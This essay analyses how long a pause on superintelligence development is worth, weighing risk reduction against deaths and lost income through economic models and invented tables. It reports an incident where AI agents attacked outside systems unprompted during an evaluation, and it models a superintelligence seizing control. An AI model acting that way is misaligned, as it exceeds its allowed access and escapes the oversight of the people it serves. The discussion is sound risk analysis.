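# Diminishing Returns to AI Delay and the Case for a Bounded Pause

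## The question of how long to wait

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that would outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work, including science, engineering and the design of further AI. Nobody has built one. People who hope for it expect cures for most diseases and perhaps an end to ageing, while others, and often the same people, fear that it could escape human control and kill everyone. Developers could lower that danger by delaying the technology and using the time to make it safer. During a delay, however, people would go on dying of illnesses that a superintelligence might have cured, and each year of safety work may well achieve less than the year before. If so, there comes a point after which another year of waiting does more harm than good. A bounded pause is a deliberate stop that ends at about that point, or on a fixed date.

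The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, compared what is lost by delaying technology with the risk of extinction, and argued that anyone who counts future generations in full should put safety ahead of speed. The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out how long people alive today should want to wait. In September 2026 the head of the AI company Anthropic urged companies and governments to slow the rate at which AI models improve (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably, according to Karpf (2026), who doubted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should police itself.

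### Superintelligence, launch, pause and slowdown

Bostrom declines to define precisely either superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He thinks the reasoning about delay does not depend on the exact definitions. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), a lawyer and a computer scientist, describe superintelligence more loosely. They expect an AI that can improve itself to become much smarter than humans in almost every respect, and then to keep improving. A regulator deciding which systems to stop would need a more precise definition, but for the question of timing it is enough that the technology could do great good sooner than anything else would, and could also do irreversible harm.

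Launch means the full deployment of superintelligent AI, treated as a single moment. Launch risk is the probability that launching at a given time causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom grants that there may be no such moment, because advances, releases and adoption by businesses may overlap over years. He keeps the single date because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he expects his conclusions to hold in messier cases. But the single date leaves out the damage an AI system can do before anyone releases it, which a later launch would not prevent. In the 2026 incident that alarmed Amodei, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems during an evaluation, though nobody had asked them to attack those systems.

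A pause is a deliberate stop in developing or deploying more capable AI, and a useful proposal for one must specify what stops and for how long. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 request was fairly narrow. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that the institute wanted a six-month pause on training any model larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market.

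In a slowdown, work continues at a lower speed. Amodei wants this, and writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The line between a slowdown and a pause is blurry in practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but also reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called that a pause. A slowdown and a pause can delay launch by the same amount, since stretching two years of work over four delays launch by two years, as a two-year halt does. But models keep getting more capable during a slowdown, which changes what safety researchers can study in the meantime.

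### "When" and "whether"

Some people oppose ever building superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist mentioned above, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause would not be enough: "It has to be a permanent ban." He reasons that people could never control a general superintelligence, because control would require a safety system that never fails, however capable the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. If he is right, safety work cannot reduce the launch risk to a tolerable level, so there is no good date to launch.

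Asking when to launch superintelligence, rather than whether to, allows for answers between now and never. A person can consistently hold that launching this year would be reckless and that launching in ten years would be wise, but couldn't express that view in a vote for or against superintelligence. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global prohibition of unlimited duration, seem to Bostrom to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

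Waiting can make AI safer only if the chance of disaster can change. Amodei argues that it isn't fixed and depends on how people build and govern the technology. Those who think the risk can fall disagree largely about how fast. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that making the risk very small would take many years, and wants a pause in AI research and development to begin as soon as possible.

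### Why three years and not four

The way to settle how long to wait is to consider one more year at a time, weighing that year's benefits against its harms and leaving aside the benefits of earlier years. Economists call this reasoning at the margin.

In an invented example, launching the AI today would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and safety work halves the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year also does harm, because people die whom the technology would have saved and its other benefits arrive late. To compare this harm with the reduction in risk, we can assume it is as bad as adding 2 percentage points to the launch risk.

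| Year of delay | Launch risk at year's end | Points of risk removed | Cost in points | Net gain from this year | Net gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 5% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Third | 2.5% | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Fourth | 1.25% | 1.25 | 2 | −0.75 | 10.75 |

Waiting is worthwhile for three years but not for a fourth. The fourth year still makes the launch safer, but it removes only 1.25 points of risk, while the delay itself loses 2 points. This is easy to miss when comparing four years of delay with none, because four years are still far better than none, with a net gain of 10.75 points. Holding out until almost no risk remains would be a larger mistake. Ten years of waiting would lose 20 points, as much as the entire initial risk, so the result would be about the same as with no delay.

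Uncomfortably, the rule favors launching after three years, even though the risk that everyone dies is still 2.5 percent, or one in forty. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to argue either that the harm from a year of waiting is less than 2 points or that the harms of waiting and launching do not belong on one scale.

The best length of delay depends on the starting risk, the loss from each year of waiting, and the speed of safety work. If the starting risk were 40 percent, the best delay would be four years, and at 80 percent it would be five, because when risk halves every year, doubling the starting risk adds only one year. If each year of waiting meant a loss of 6 points, only the first year would be worthwhile, and above 10 points no delay would be. If a year of safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk instead of half, the first year would reduce risk by 2 points but lose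 2 points through waiting, so delay would have no net benefit.

The best delay is an interior optimum if it is longer than zero but finite, and a corner solution if it is best to launch at once or never. In Bostrom's model, never launching is best when the starting risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. His formula for the best launch date makes the same comparison as the table, but continuously instead of year by year.

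The argument assumes that the yearly loss from waiting does not fall, that each further year of waiting reduces risk by less than the last, and that someone can pause AI development and restart it.

The premise about the harm of each extra year of waiting is a little stronger than the argument needs. The conclusion still holds if that harm falls, as long as it falls more slowly than the benefit. But a sharp drop would change the answer. If doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer, and Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be later. In the table, a fourth year would be worth taking if it did 1 point of harm.

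We can expect safety gains to shrink eventually because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, but the gains may grow at the start. Suppose the first year of delay removed 1 point of risk and the second removed 8, while each year did 2 points of harm. Someone who stopped at the first year that did more harm than good would launch immediately and miss the larger gain in the second year. Amodei thinks something similar was true of the pause proposed in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to show the dangerous behavior that researchers needed to study, and he compares working on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a year of safety work has become more valuable since then, and looking one year ahead is not a reliable way to decide when to launch until that value stops rising.

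Control over timing is the weakest of the three. Bostrom admits to writing as though the world could simply choose the date, but nobody has full control, and companies and governments want different things. A pause also has to end when it should, which requires an authority that can lift it as well as impose it.

### Whose lives count

Both columns of the table depend on a moral choice, because "cost" and "risk" mean cost and risk to somebody.

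The person-affecting view considers only how people who already exist fare. On this view, extinction is terrible because it cuts short the lives of everyone alive, but the billions who would never be born do not add to the loss. Bostrom adopts this view in the 2026 paper, and it strengthens his objection to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette. Hunt and Yampolskiy had likened building it to playing with a live round in almost every chamber. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar comparison, objecting to private companies playing the game with the whole human race for gain, as reported by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunication agency. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette walks away unharmed, and Bostrom prefers the case of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient, but if it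 succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Without it, the patient can expect some months of life, with a small but rising daily risk of death. It may be wise to wait for a more skillful surgeon, though the disease continues in the meantime. The disease stands for ordinary mortality, the operation for launching superintelligence, and the better surgeon for progress in safety.

The comparison counters Hunt and Yampolskiy's claim that "there's no hurry to develop superintelligence," which is false for someone who is eighty or gravely ill if the technology can do what its advocates expect. It does not address Russell's complaint about who imposes the risk on whom. A heart patient consents to the operation, whereas a few companies or governments would decide for everybody whether to launch superintelligence.

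The impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people. Extinction would prevent all the generations that might have followed, and a delay of some years looks small by comparison. The surgery comparison also fits less well, because every living person will die without some medical breakthrough, but humanity can continue as new people replace those who die. The danger to humanity while it waits is background existential risk, the yearly chance that something other than the AI launch, such as an engineered pandemic, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. If that chance is low, there is much less reason to hurry. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, so the delays he calculates, which are mostly short, are based on the interests of people now alive.

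## What a year of delay costs

In the previous section's invented table, each year of waiting counted as much as 2 points of launch risk. That figure covers deaths, lost income and continued exposure to other catastrophes that a superintelligence might have prevented. Philosophers and economists have tried to measure all of these, and on most assumptions the deaths matter far more than the lost income.

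### Deaths during the wait

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or 62 million a year. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so background mortality (the yearly chance that a person alive today dies of ordinary causes before launch) now averages roughly 0.75 percent.

Bostrom, however, uses a constant 2.5 percent annual chance of death in his calculations. He subtracts the age of the median person, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73 years worldwide, and rounds the difference to 40 remaining years. If the chance of dying is the same every year, the average remaining lifetime is one divided by that chance, so 40 remaining years implies a chance of 2.5 percent. At that rate, more than 200 million people would die in the coming year, over three times the actual number.

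The gap arises because the world's population is young. Young people seldom die, so the death rate is low now, and births keep it low for the population as a whole. But the group of people now alive gains no newborns, so its death rate will climb as they age. If that rate stayed at 0.75 percent, they would live another 133 years on average, which is absurd. The constant 2.5 percent gives a realistic average lifetime, but it spreads the deaths of old age evenly over the years and so puts far too many of them in the next decade.

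For a rough calculation, suppose the death rate of people now alive starts at 0.75 percent a year and grows by 3.8 percent annually. They would then live about 40 more years on average.

| Length of wait | Share who die at a constant 2.5% | Share who die at a rate that starts at 0.75% and rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 12% | 4% |
| 10 years | 22% | 9% |
| 20 years | 39% | 20% |
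| 40 years | 63% | 50% |

The rising rate takes more than 30 years to reach 2.5 percent. Using the constant rate causes little error when choosing between launching now and never launching, because that choice depends on how many years people have left in total. But it overstates the deaths from waiting one more year about threefold, and correcting it lengthens the delay worth accepting. Both rates are averages, and most of the people who die during a short wait are old or already ill.

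We can convert these deaths into points of launch risk. A person who dies a month before a successful launch loses the same future as a person killed by a failed one. If the launch were certain to succeed, then, losing 1 percent of people while waiting would be about as bad as adding 1 point of launch risk. If the launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, those who die waiting have lost only an 80 percent chance of that future, so the cost is a fifth smaller. At Bostrom's death rate a year of waiting then costs about 2 points, as in the invented table. At the present death rate it costs about 0.6. (Both figures should be slightly lower, since people also get to live through the year of waiting.)

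### Would a launch save those lives?

All this assumes that the people who die during the wait would otherwise have lived for a very long time. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch everyone's annual risk of death drops to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 percent. Most deaths in that group are from accidents and other external causes. He uses 0.07 percent, which gives an average remaining lifespan of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

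The 1,400 years are how long people would live on average if their bodies stopped ageing at about 22 and the world remained as dangerous as it is for young adults today; they are not a biological forecast. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides, and because he leaves out possibilities such as copying minds onto computers. But it is conservative only if ageing can be stopped altogether. He also considers a case where it can't be, and the average person gets 60 more years instead of 40. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and quality of life stays the same, the highest risk worth accepting then falls from 97 percent to 33 percent. (A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years and a two-thirds chance of 60 are each worth about as much as a certain 40.) Curing cancer and heart disease would not by itself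 justify risks as high as those his simplest comparison allows.

In the models, mortality drops at the moment of launch. But in discussing treatments that weaker AI systems might discover before launch, Bostrom points out that many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. Much of that would still be true after launch. A superintelligence might design a promising drug very quickly, but researchers would learn whether it keeps sixty-year-olds from ageing only as those people get older, unless they found early signs that reliably predict the outcome. Doctors have never reversed ageing in a human, so nobody has good evidence on whether a superintelligence would need two years or thirty to do it.

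A long lag between launch and cure does little to reduce the loss from delay. If the cure takes twenty years to arrive after launch, then postponing the launch from 2030 to 2031 postpones the cure from 2050 to 2051. A year's worth of people still miss it, though they are the people who would have died in 2050 rather than in 2030. The lag does reduce the value of launching at all. At the rising death rate above, one in five people now alive would die before the cure came, having run the launch risk for little in return. The loss from delay is smaller if the waiting itself shortens the lag, for instance because doctors spend the extra year testing treatments that existing AI helped to design.

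### Lost income

A superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much danger would be worth accepting for that wealth. In his first model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth. Each year the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. When the planner switches the AI off, growth stops and the survivors keep what they have gained.

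To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The planner then chooses the number of years, *T*, that maximizes

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption today, and u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c. The first factor is the chance of survival, which shrinks as the AI runs for longer. The second is how well the survivors live. The planner should continue until

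v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, since the usual estimates value a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. With growth g of 10 percent and a risk δ of 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so the planner stops when v reaches 10.

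How long the planner should run the AI depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. Jones finds that the planner should then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. When γ is 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the total risk is 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never switches the AI on, because g/δ (the growth rate divided by the yearly risk) is only 5, and Americans already value a year of life at 6 times their annual consumption.

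Jones then builds a second model that more closely resembles an AI launch, with a single risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting for various benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
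|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. With γ at 2 and the other numbers Jones uses, an average American gets 6 units of wellbeing a year and an infinitely rich person gets 7. Waiting a year for infinite wealth therefore deprives the American of at most one unit, equal to a sixth of a year of life as it is now. The loss from deaths during that year is larger, because if 0.75 percent of people die and each loses only 40 years, the average loss is 0.3 years per person. If each loses 1,400 years, the average loss is more than ten years.

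The income lost by waiting matters more to the wellbeing of poorer people. By the same formula, a person who consumes a quarter as much as the average American gets 3 units of wellbeing a year, and unlimited wealth would add 4, compared with 1 for the American. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from his institute at Stanford, Jones observes that poor countries may therefore be more willing than rich ones to accept the danger. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

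Longer lives change the results much more than money does. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units", because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. His planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and 1 percent of people die each year, so the value of future years of life falls by 2 percent a year. Halving mortality reduces that rate to 1.5 percent, which makes the life ahead worth a third more in total. A 25 percent chance of losing everything would exactly cancel that gain, and extra consumption accounts for the few points above 25. With Bostrom's death rate after launch, the same reasoning gives 46 percent. This is far below his 97 percent, mainly because he starts from a higher death rate and, in that comparison,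 doesn't discount future years of life.

People may reasonably object to measuring individual deaths and extinction in the same units. Growiec and Prettner (2025) distinguish the risk of individual death from the risk of human extinction. They find that having children can partly or fully offset the individual risk, depending on how the model treats altruism between generations, but nothing comparable offsets extinction. Jones accepts that many people would not consider a 10 percent chance of extinction equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population, and that his limits may be too high for them.

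A superintelligence could also improve life in ways other than money, such as by ending chronic pain or tedious work. Bostrom allows for this by giving each year after launch a higher weight than a year before it, and finds that this shortens the best delay only modestly. Once people expect to live for centuries, the few years before launch are a tiny part of their lives, so making the later years even better hardly changes the comparison.

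Jones's planner chooses between using the AI and going without it, so none of his cut-offs measures the loss from a delay. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the first model to pauses. Houlden first let the economy grow by 2 percent a year when the AI is off, which makes going without it less of a sacrifice. In one case with γ close to 1, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. He then modelled a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, assuming that the pause would lower the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause was worthwhile only if the value of extra consumption fell slowly and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9 percent. At best it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while the losses in other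 cases were around 0.4 percent.

Houlden also calculated the best length of pause and at first found that few cases justified any. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and with the error corrected, some pauses are worthwhile in his model. The model's planner considers only growth and extinction. If it also counted longer lives as a benefit of AI, each month of pause would mean a greater loss, but survival would also be more valuable.

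In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much income people should give up for safety. He starts from the $10 million at which American government agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. His main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction about ten years away, no more than half of which can be removed by any amount of spending. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8 percent of national income each year on reducing the risk. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in a third of them, essentially because the risk was low or the spending achieved little. Jones counts only the interests of people now alive.

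A pause, like spending on safety, gives up income to reduce risk. At the standard value of $10 million per life, an American should be willing to give up a year's income for a pause that removed one percentage point of risk, if waiting caused no deaths. But deaths during the wait count at the same value, so a 0.75 percent chance of dying costs $75,000 per person if AI would have prevented the death. The cost of a pause therefore depends much more on whether AI would cure ageing soon than on how much richer it would make people.

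### Other catastrophes

A nuclear war or an engineered plague might kill people while they wait for superintelligence. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares this danger with the safety a delay could add. He guesses that each year of research on controlling AI reduces risk by about 1 percentage point. For the danger of waiting, he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*.

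The risk from some dangers accumulates for as long as humanity is exposed to them. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 10,000 from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and at 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. McAleese adds such risks up to 0.003 percent a year, about 1/300 of the risk that a year of safety research would remove. He writes that if these were the only dangers besides AI, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

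The risks from future inventions are larger. Ord puts the chance that engineered pandemics cause an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30. Other man-made threats and unforeseen ones bring the total to about 8 percent, nearly as high as his 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is 0.08 percent a year, only about a tenth of ordinary mortality. It therefore adds rather little to the harm of waiting for people alive today, but it is most of the harm if we also count future generations.

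But such risks may not be spread evenly. If a superintelligence came before cheap tools for building viruses, it might help defend against those viruses, leaving humanity one dangerous transition to survive instead of two. This is the best argument McAleese finds for hurrying, though hurrying would also leave less time to make the AI safe. He would rather slow the other dangerous technologies too and speed up protective ones, which would make delaying AI less dangerous.

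Forecasters expect the biological danger to grow. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports a tournament in which experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 1.2 percent chance of happening by 2030 and 8 percent by 2050. The proven forecasters gave 0.25 and 1.5 percent. For both groups, the yearly chance roughly doubles after 2030. Even so, on the experts' numbers, a plague that killed exactly 1 percent of people would add only about 0.003 percent a year to expected mortality. A far deadlier pathogen could make waiting much more harmful, but the two groups disagree widely about how likely one is. Clancy calculates that the experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is 140 times the proven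 forecasters' estimate.

### Does the cost stay the same?

The case for a best length of delay relies on the assumption that each further year of waiting causes at least about as much loss as the year before. Ageing makes this likely, since the annual death rate used earlier rises from 0.75 percent to about 1.1 percent after ten years. Success in safety work also increases the loss, because people who die waiting then miss a launch that is more likely to go well. If 0.75 percent of people die in a year, the loss is less than 0.4 percentage points when the launch risk is 50 percent, but 0.7 points when the risk is 5 percent.

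Waiting could also become more dangerous if powerful AI already exists. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of superintelligence could help people make new bioweapons, run vast swarms of armed drones or destabilize governments. They could also raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall.

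Medical progress could offset the rise in the death rate of people now alive. In the same illustration, keeping that rate steady would require doctors to lower the risk of death at every age by nearly 4 percent a year. A treatment for ageing would lower the risk far more. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting nine and a half years does now, since the risk would stay at the full rate for five years and fall to a tenth of it for the other 45. People could become more willing to wait as soon as they expected the treatment, even before it had saved anyone.

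Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this is. He thinks it is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, because medicine would have more time to advance. It seems safe to assume that the harm from each year of delay will stay the same or rise slowly if the delay lasts only a few years. That assumption is much weaker for a delay of several decades, and the later years could do little harm.

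The loss from a pause also depends on what it stops. Bostrom notes that specialized AI could produce a breakthrough against ageing without anyone launching a superintelligence. A pause on all AI research would hold back that work too, but the narrower pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would have let most of it continue.

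## How much risk a year of delay removes

If a successful launch would end ageing and the launch risk is 20 percent, a year of waiting is as bad for people now alive as adding about 0.6 percentage points to the launch risk. The year is worth waiting only if it lowers the risk by more than that. If we plot launch risk against the length of the delay, the steepness of the curve shows how much risk another year removes, which is almost none where the curve is flat.

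Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses Bostrom's results in the tenth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He points out that Bostrom's preference for fairly short delays holds even when a launch today would have a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, because it depends roughly on how fast that probability falls rather than on how high it starts.

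### A constant fraction each year

Bostrom's basic model has the launch risk fall at a constant relative rate. Let r₀ be the launch risk today, and let s be the rate of safety progress, which is the fraction of the remaining launch risk that a year of safety work removes. After t years of delay the launch risk is

r(t) = r₀ × (1 − s)^t

Each year of delay removes fewer percentage points of risk than the year before, as in the first section's table, where s was one half. If the launch risk starts at 40 percent and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the first year removes 8 points, the second 6.4, the third 5.1 and the tenth 1.1.

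The real curve may not have this exact shape. The formula assumes, for example, that safety work can eventually remove all of the risk. If waiting cannot reduce some of the risk, the curve levels off above zero and each year of delay removes less risk than the formula predicts.

Some form of diminishing returns has to hold in the long run because risk cannot fall below zero. If the launch risk is 20 percent today, all future years of safety work combined can remove at most 20 percentage points, so no more than ten of those years can remove 2 points or more. People can reasonably dispute when the gains start to shrink and whether they grow first.

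Carlsmith uses an annual death rate of 0.75 percent and a background existential risk of 0.1 percent a year. He concludes that a year of delay is worthwhile if it removes somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of risk. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The difficulty depends on the starting risk, as the table shows for the two rates he uses.

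| Launch risk at start of year | Rate of safety progress needed to remove 0.75 points | Rate needed to remove 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 3.75% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 2% |
| 1% | 75% | 10% |

When the launch risk is 20 percent, even slow safety work justifies a year's wait, but at 1 percent, a year of work would have to remove three quarters of the remaining risk to make up for the deaths during the delay. A successful pause lowers the risk, so the rate of progress that justified the first year eventually won't justify another. Carlsmith criticizes advocates of restraint who ignore this. Some would keep waiting at a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast it is falling, and some want something close to a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

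### Why the gains may shrink early

Bostrom and Carlsmith both assume that researchers will solve the easier problems first. Carlsmith expects the first few years of extra time to be the most valuable for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He is therefore less troubled that governments might be unable to hold a pause beyond those years.

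Researchers also learn less when they cannot study the system that will eventually be dangerous. Bostrom writes that before AGI exists, they can examine weaker systems, develop theory and devise methods that seem likely to work on stronger ones. But they can test only so much, because they do not know which algorithms and designs will produce AGI. If a pause holds AI at its current level for many years, researchers will gradually run out of things to learn from existing models and will have to guess about the rest.

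Lack of access to more advanced AI produces diminishing returns only while capabilities stand still. If capabilities keep advancing during the delay, the gains can grow, because researchers learn more in later years than in earlier ones. Bostrom also expects a burst of progress when researchers first get access to AGI itself. A smooth exponential curve therefore fits a long halt better than a slowdown.

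### Why the gains may grow first

Suppose that a good future depends on solving several separate problems, and that failing at any one of them ruins the result. An example from online debates about pausing AI shows how this changes the curve. With a single problem, let the chance of having solved it after x years of delay be

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of solving one problem, f(x), is 50 percent today, and the chance of failure halves every ten years. If there are four such independent problems, the chance of solving all of them is f(x)⁴. The table adds a case with eight problems.

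| | One problem | Four problems | Eight problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success today | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Gain in first decade | 25 points | 25 points | 10 points |
| Gain in second decade | 12.5 points | 27 points | 24 points |
| Gain in third decade | 6 points | 19 points | 25 points |
| Gain in fourth decade | 3 points | 11 points | 18 points |

Researchers make the same progress on each problem in all three columns. With one problem, the gain halves every decade from the start. With four, the gain is slightly larger in the second decade than in the first, and with eight it is largest in the third. Solving one problem achieves little while the others will probably go unsolved, so early work doesn't help much until later work has dealt with the rest.

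With N problems, the gain from each extra year of delay peaks when the chance that any given problem remains unsolved has fallen to 1/N. This gain is the slope of f(x)^N, which equals N × f(x)^(N−1) × f′(x). The middle factor rises as the other problems come closer to a solution, while f′(x), the speed of progress on a single problem, halves every decade. With two problems, the chance is already 1/2 today, so the gains shrink from the beginning. With four problems the gains peak after ten years, and with eight they peak after twenty.

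Eight is a realistic number of conditions for some plans. The essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that Google's safety plan depends on. It adds that there are many more, and that the plan would fail if any one condition were not met. Even if each condition is probably true, it is much less likely that all of them are.

Two things weaken the argument as a guide to launch risk. First, the example counts only a near-optimal future as success, one in which humanity keeps most of what it could have achieved, and surviving the launch probably requires solving fewer problems. Second, the problems may be connected. If a single advance, such as a reliable way to read an AI's intentions, would help with all four, they behave more like one problem and the gains from delay shrink sooner.

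Safety plans can also contain alternatives. According to the same essay, one condition of Google's plan holds if developers can align the AI that does the early safety work, if they can easily spot its misalignment, or if it doesn't need to be aligned. Suppose any one of four independent methods would be enough, and each has a 50 percent chance of working today. The chance that all four fail is 6 percent today and 0.4 percent after ten years. The first decade of delay removes about 6 percentage points of risk, and all later decades together remove less than half a point. The gains from delay should therefore rise at first if many things must go right, but fall off very quickly if any one of several safeguards is enough.

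How long the gains keep rising also depends on the speed of research. In the example, the chance of failing at each problem takes ten years to halve. If it halved every year, as the launch risk did in the invented table at the start, the gains from solving four problems would begin to shrink after one year instead of ten. Someone choosing between a two-year and a five-year pause could then mostly ignore the period of rising gains.

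When catastrophe is almost certain, the yearly gains from delay can rise at first, even without separate problems. If a launched superintelligence had 100 opportunities to seize control, each with a 4.5 percent chance of success, the overall risk would be 99 percent. If a year of safety work halved the chance of success at each opportunity, the overall risk would fall only to 90 percent. Three more years of equally good work would bring it to 68, 43 and then 25 percent, so the yearly gains would be about 9, 22, 25 and 19 points. If the overall risk started at 75 percent instead, the first year would remove more than any later one. This may partly explain why people who consider catastrophe almost inevitable see so little use in a short pause, since on their assumptions the first year achieves less than the third.

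Each year of delay could also remove more risk than the last if researchers became more capable. One possibility raised in the same online debate is that a long pause would give humanity time to enhance human intelligence, and each new generation of enhanced people would speed up work on the remaining problems. Yudkowsky and Soares favor something like this because they think today's most brilliant people are not intelligent enough to solve alignment.

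Carlsmith expects any enhancement of biological brains to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to make the technique work, people would have to benefit from it, and those people would then have to do the research at the speed of human thought. A computer simulation of a whole human brain could think faster than that and run in many copies. But he judges that working simulations are still quite far away, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. Neither approach would help much during a pause of two or three years, but they could make the second or third decade of a longer pause more productive than the first.

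A long pause might also improve government decisions about AI. People might come to understand the risks well enough to agree on a sensible policy, such as keeping development stopped until the danger is acceptable. The last bit of progress needed for such an agreement could be worth more than all the years before it. But this is hard to plan around, because nobody knows how close governments are to that point. Governments might also wrongly believe they had reached it.

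### Two good lengths of delay

If the gains shrink at first and grow again later, two lengths of delay can be sensible, while the lengths in between are worse. In this invented example, researchers solve the easy problems within three years, then make little progress until a generation of enhanced scientists begins work in year 15. Each year of waiting subtracts 1 point, which is about the average over twenty years if death rates rise as the previous section assumed, since about a fifth of people now alive would die in that time.

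| Length of delay | Launch risk | Points removed so far | Net gain after the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 25% | 15 | 12 |
| 15 years | 22% | 18 | 3 |
| 20 years | 7% | 33 | 13 |
| 25 years | 4% | 36 | 11 |

Delays of three and twenty years are both local optima, meaning that each is better than a slightly shorter or longer delay. Looking only one year ahead would again be misleading, since it would lead us to end the delay after three years.

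Small disagreements about the harm from waiting then lead to very different policies. If each year of waiting subtracts 1.5 points, the three-year delay has a net gain of 10.5 points and the twenty-year delay only 3. If each year subtracts half a point, the net gains are 13.5 and 23. People who agree entirely about how safety research will go will therefore argue over whether to wait three years or twenty, whereas with a single optimum they would argue over three or four.

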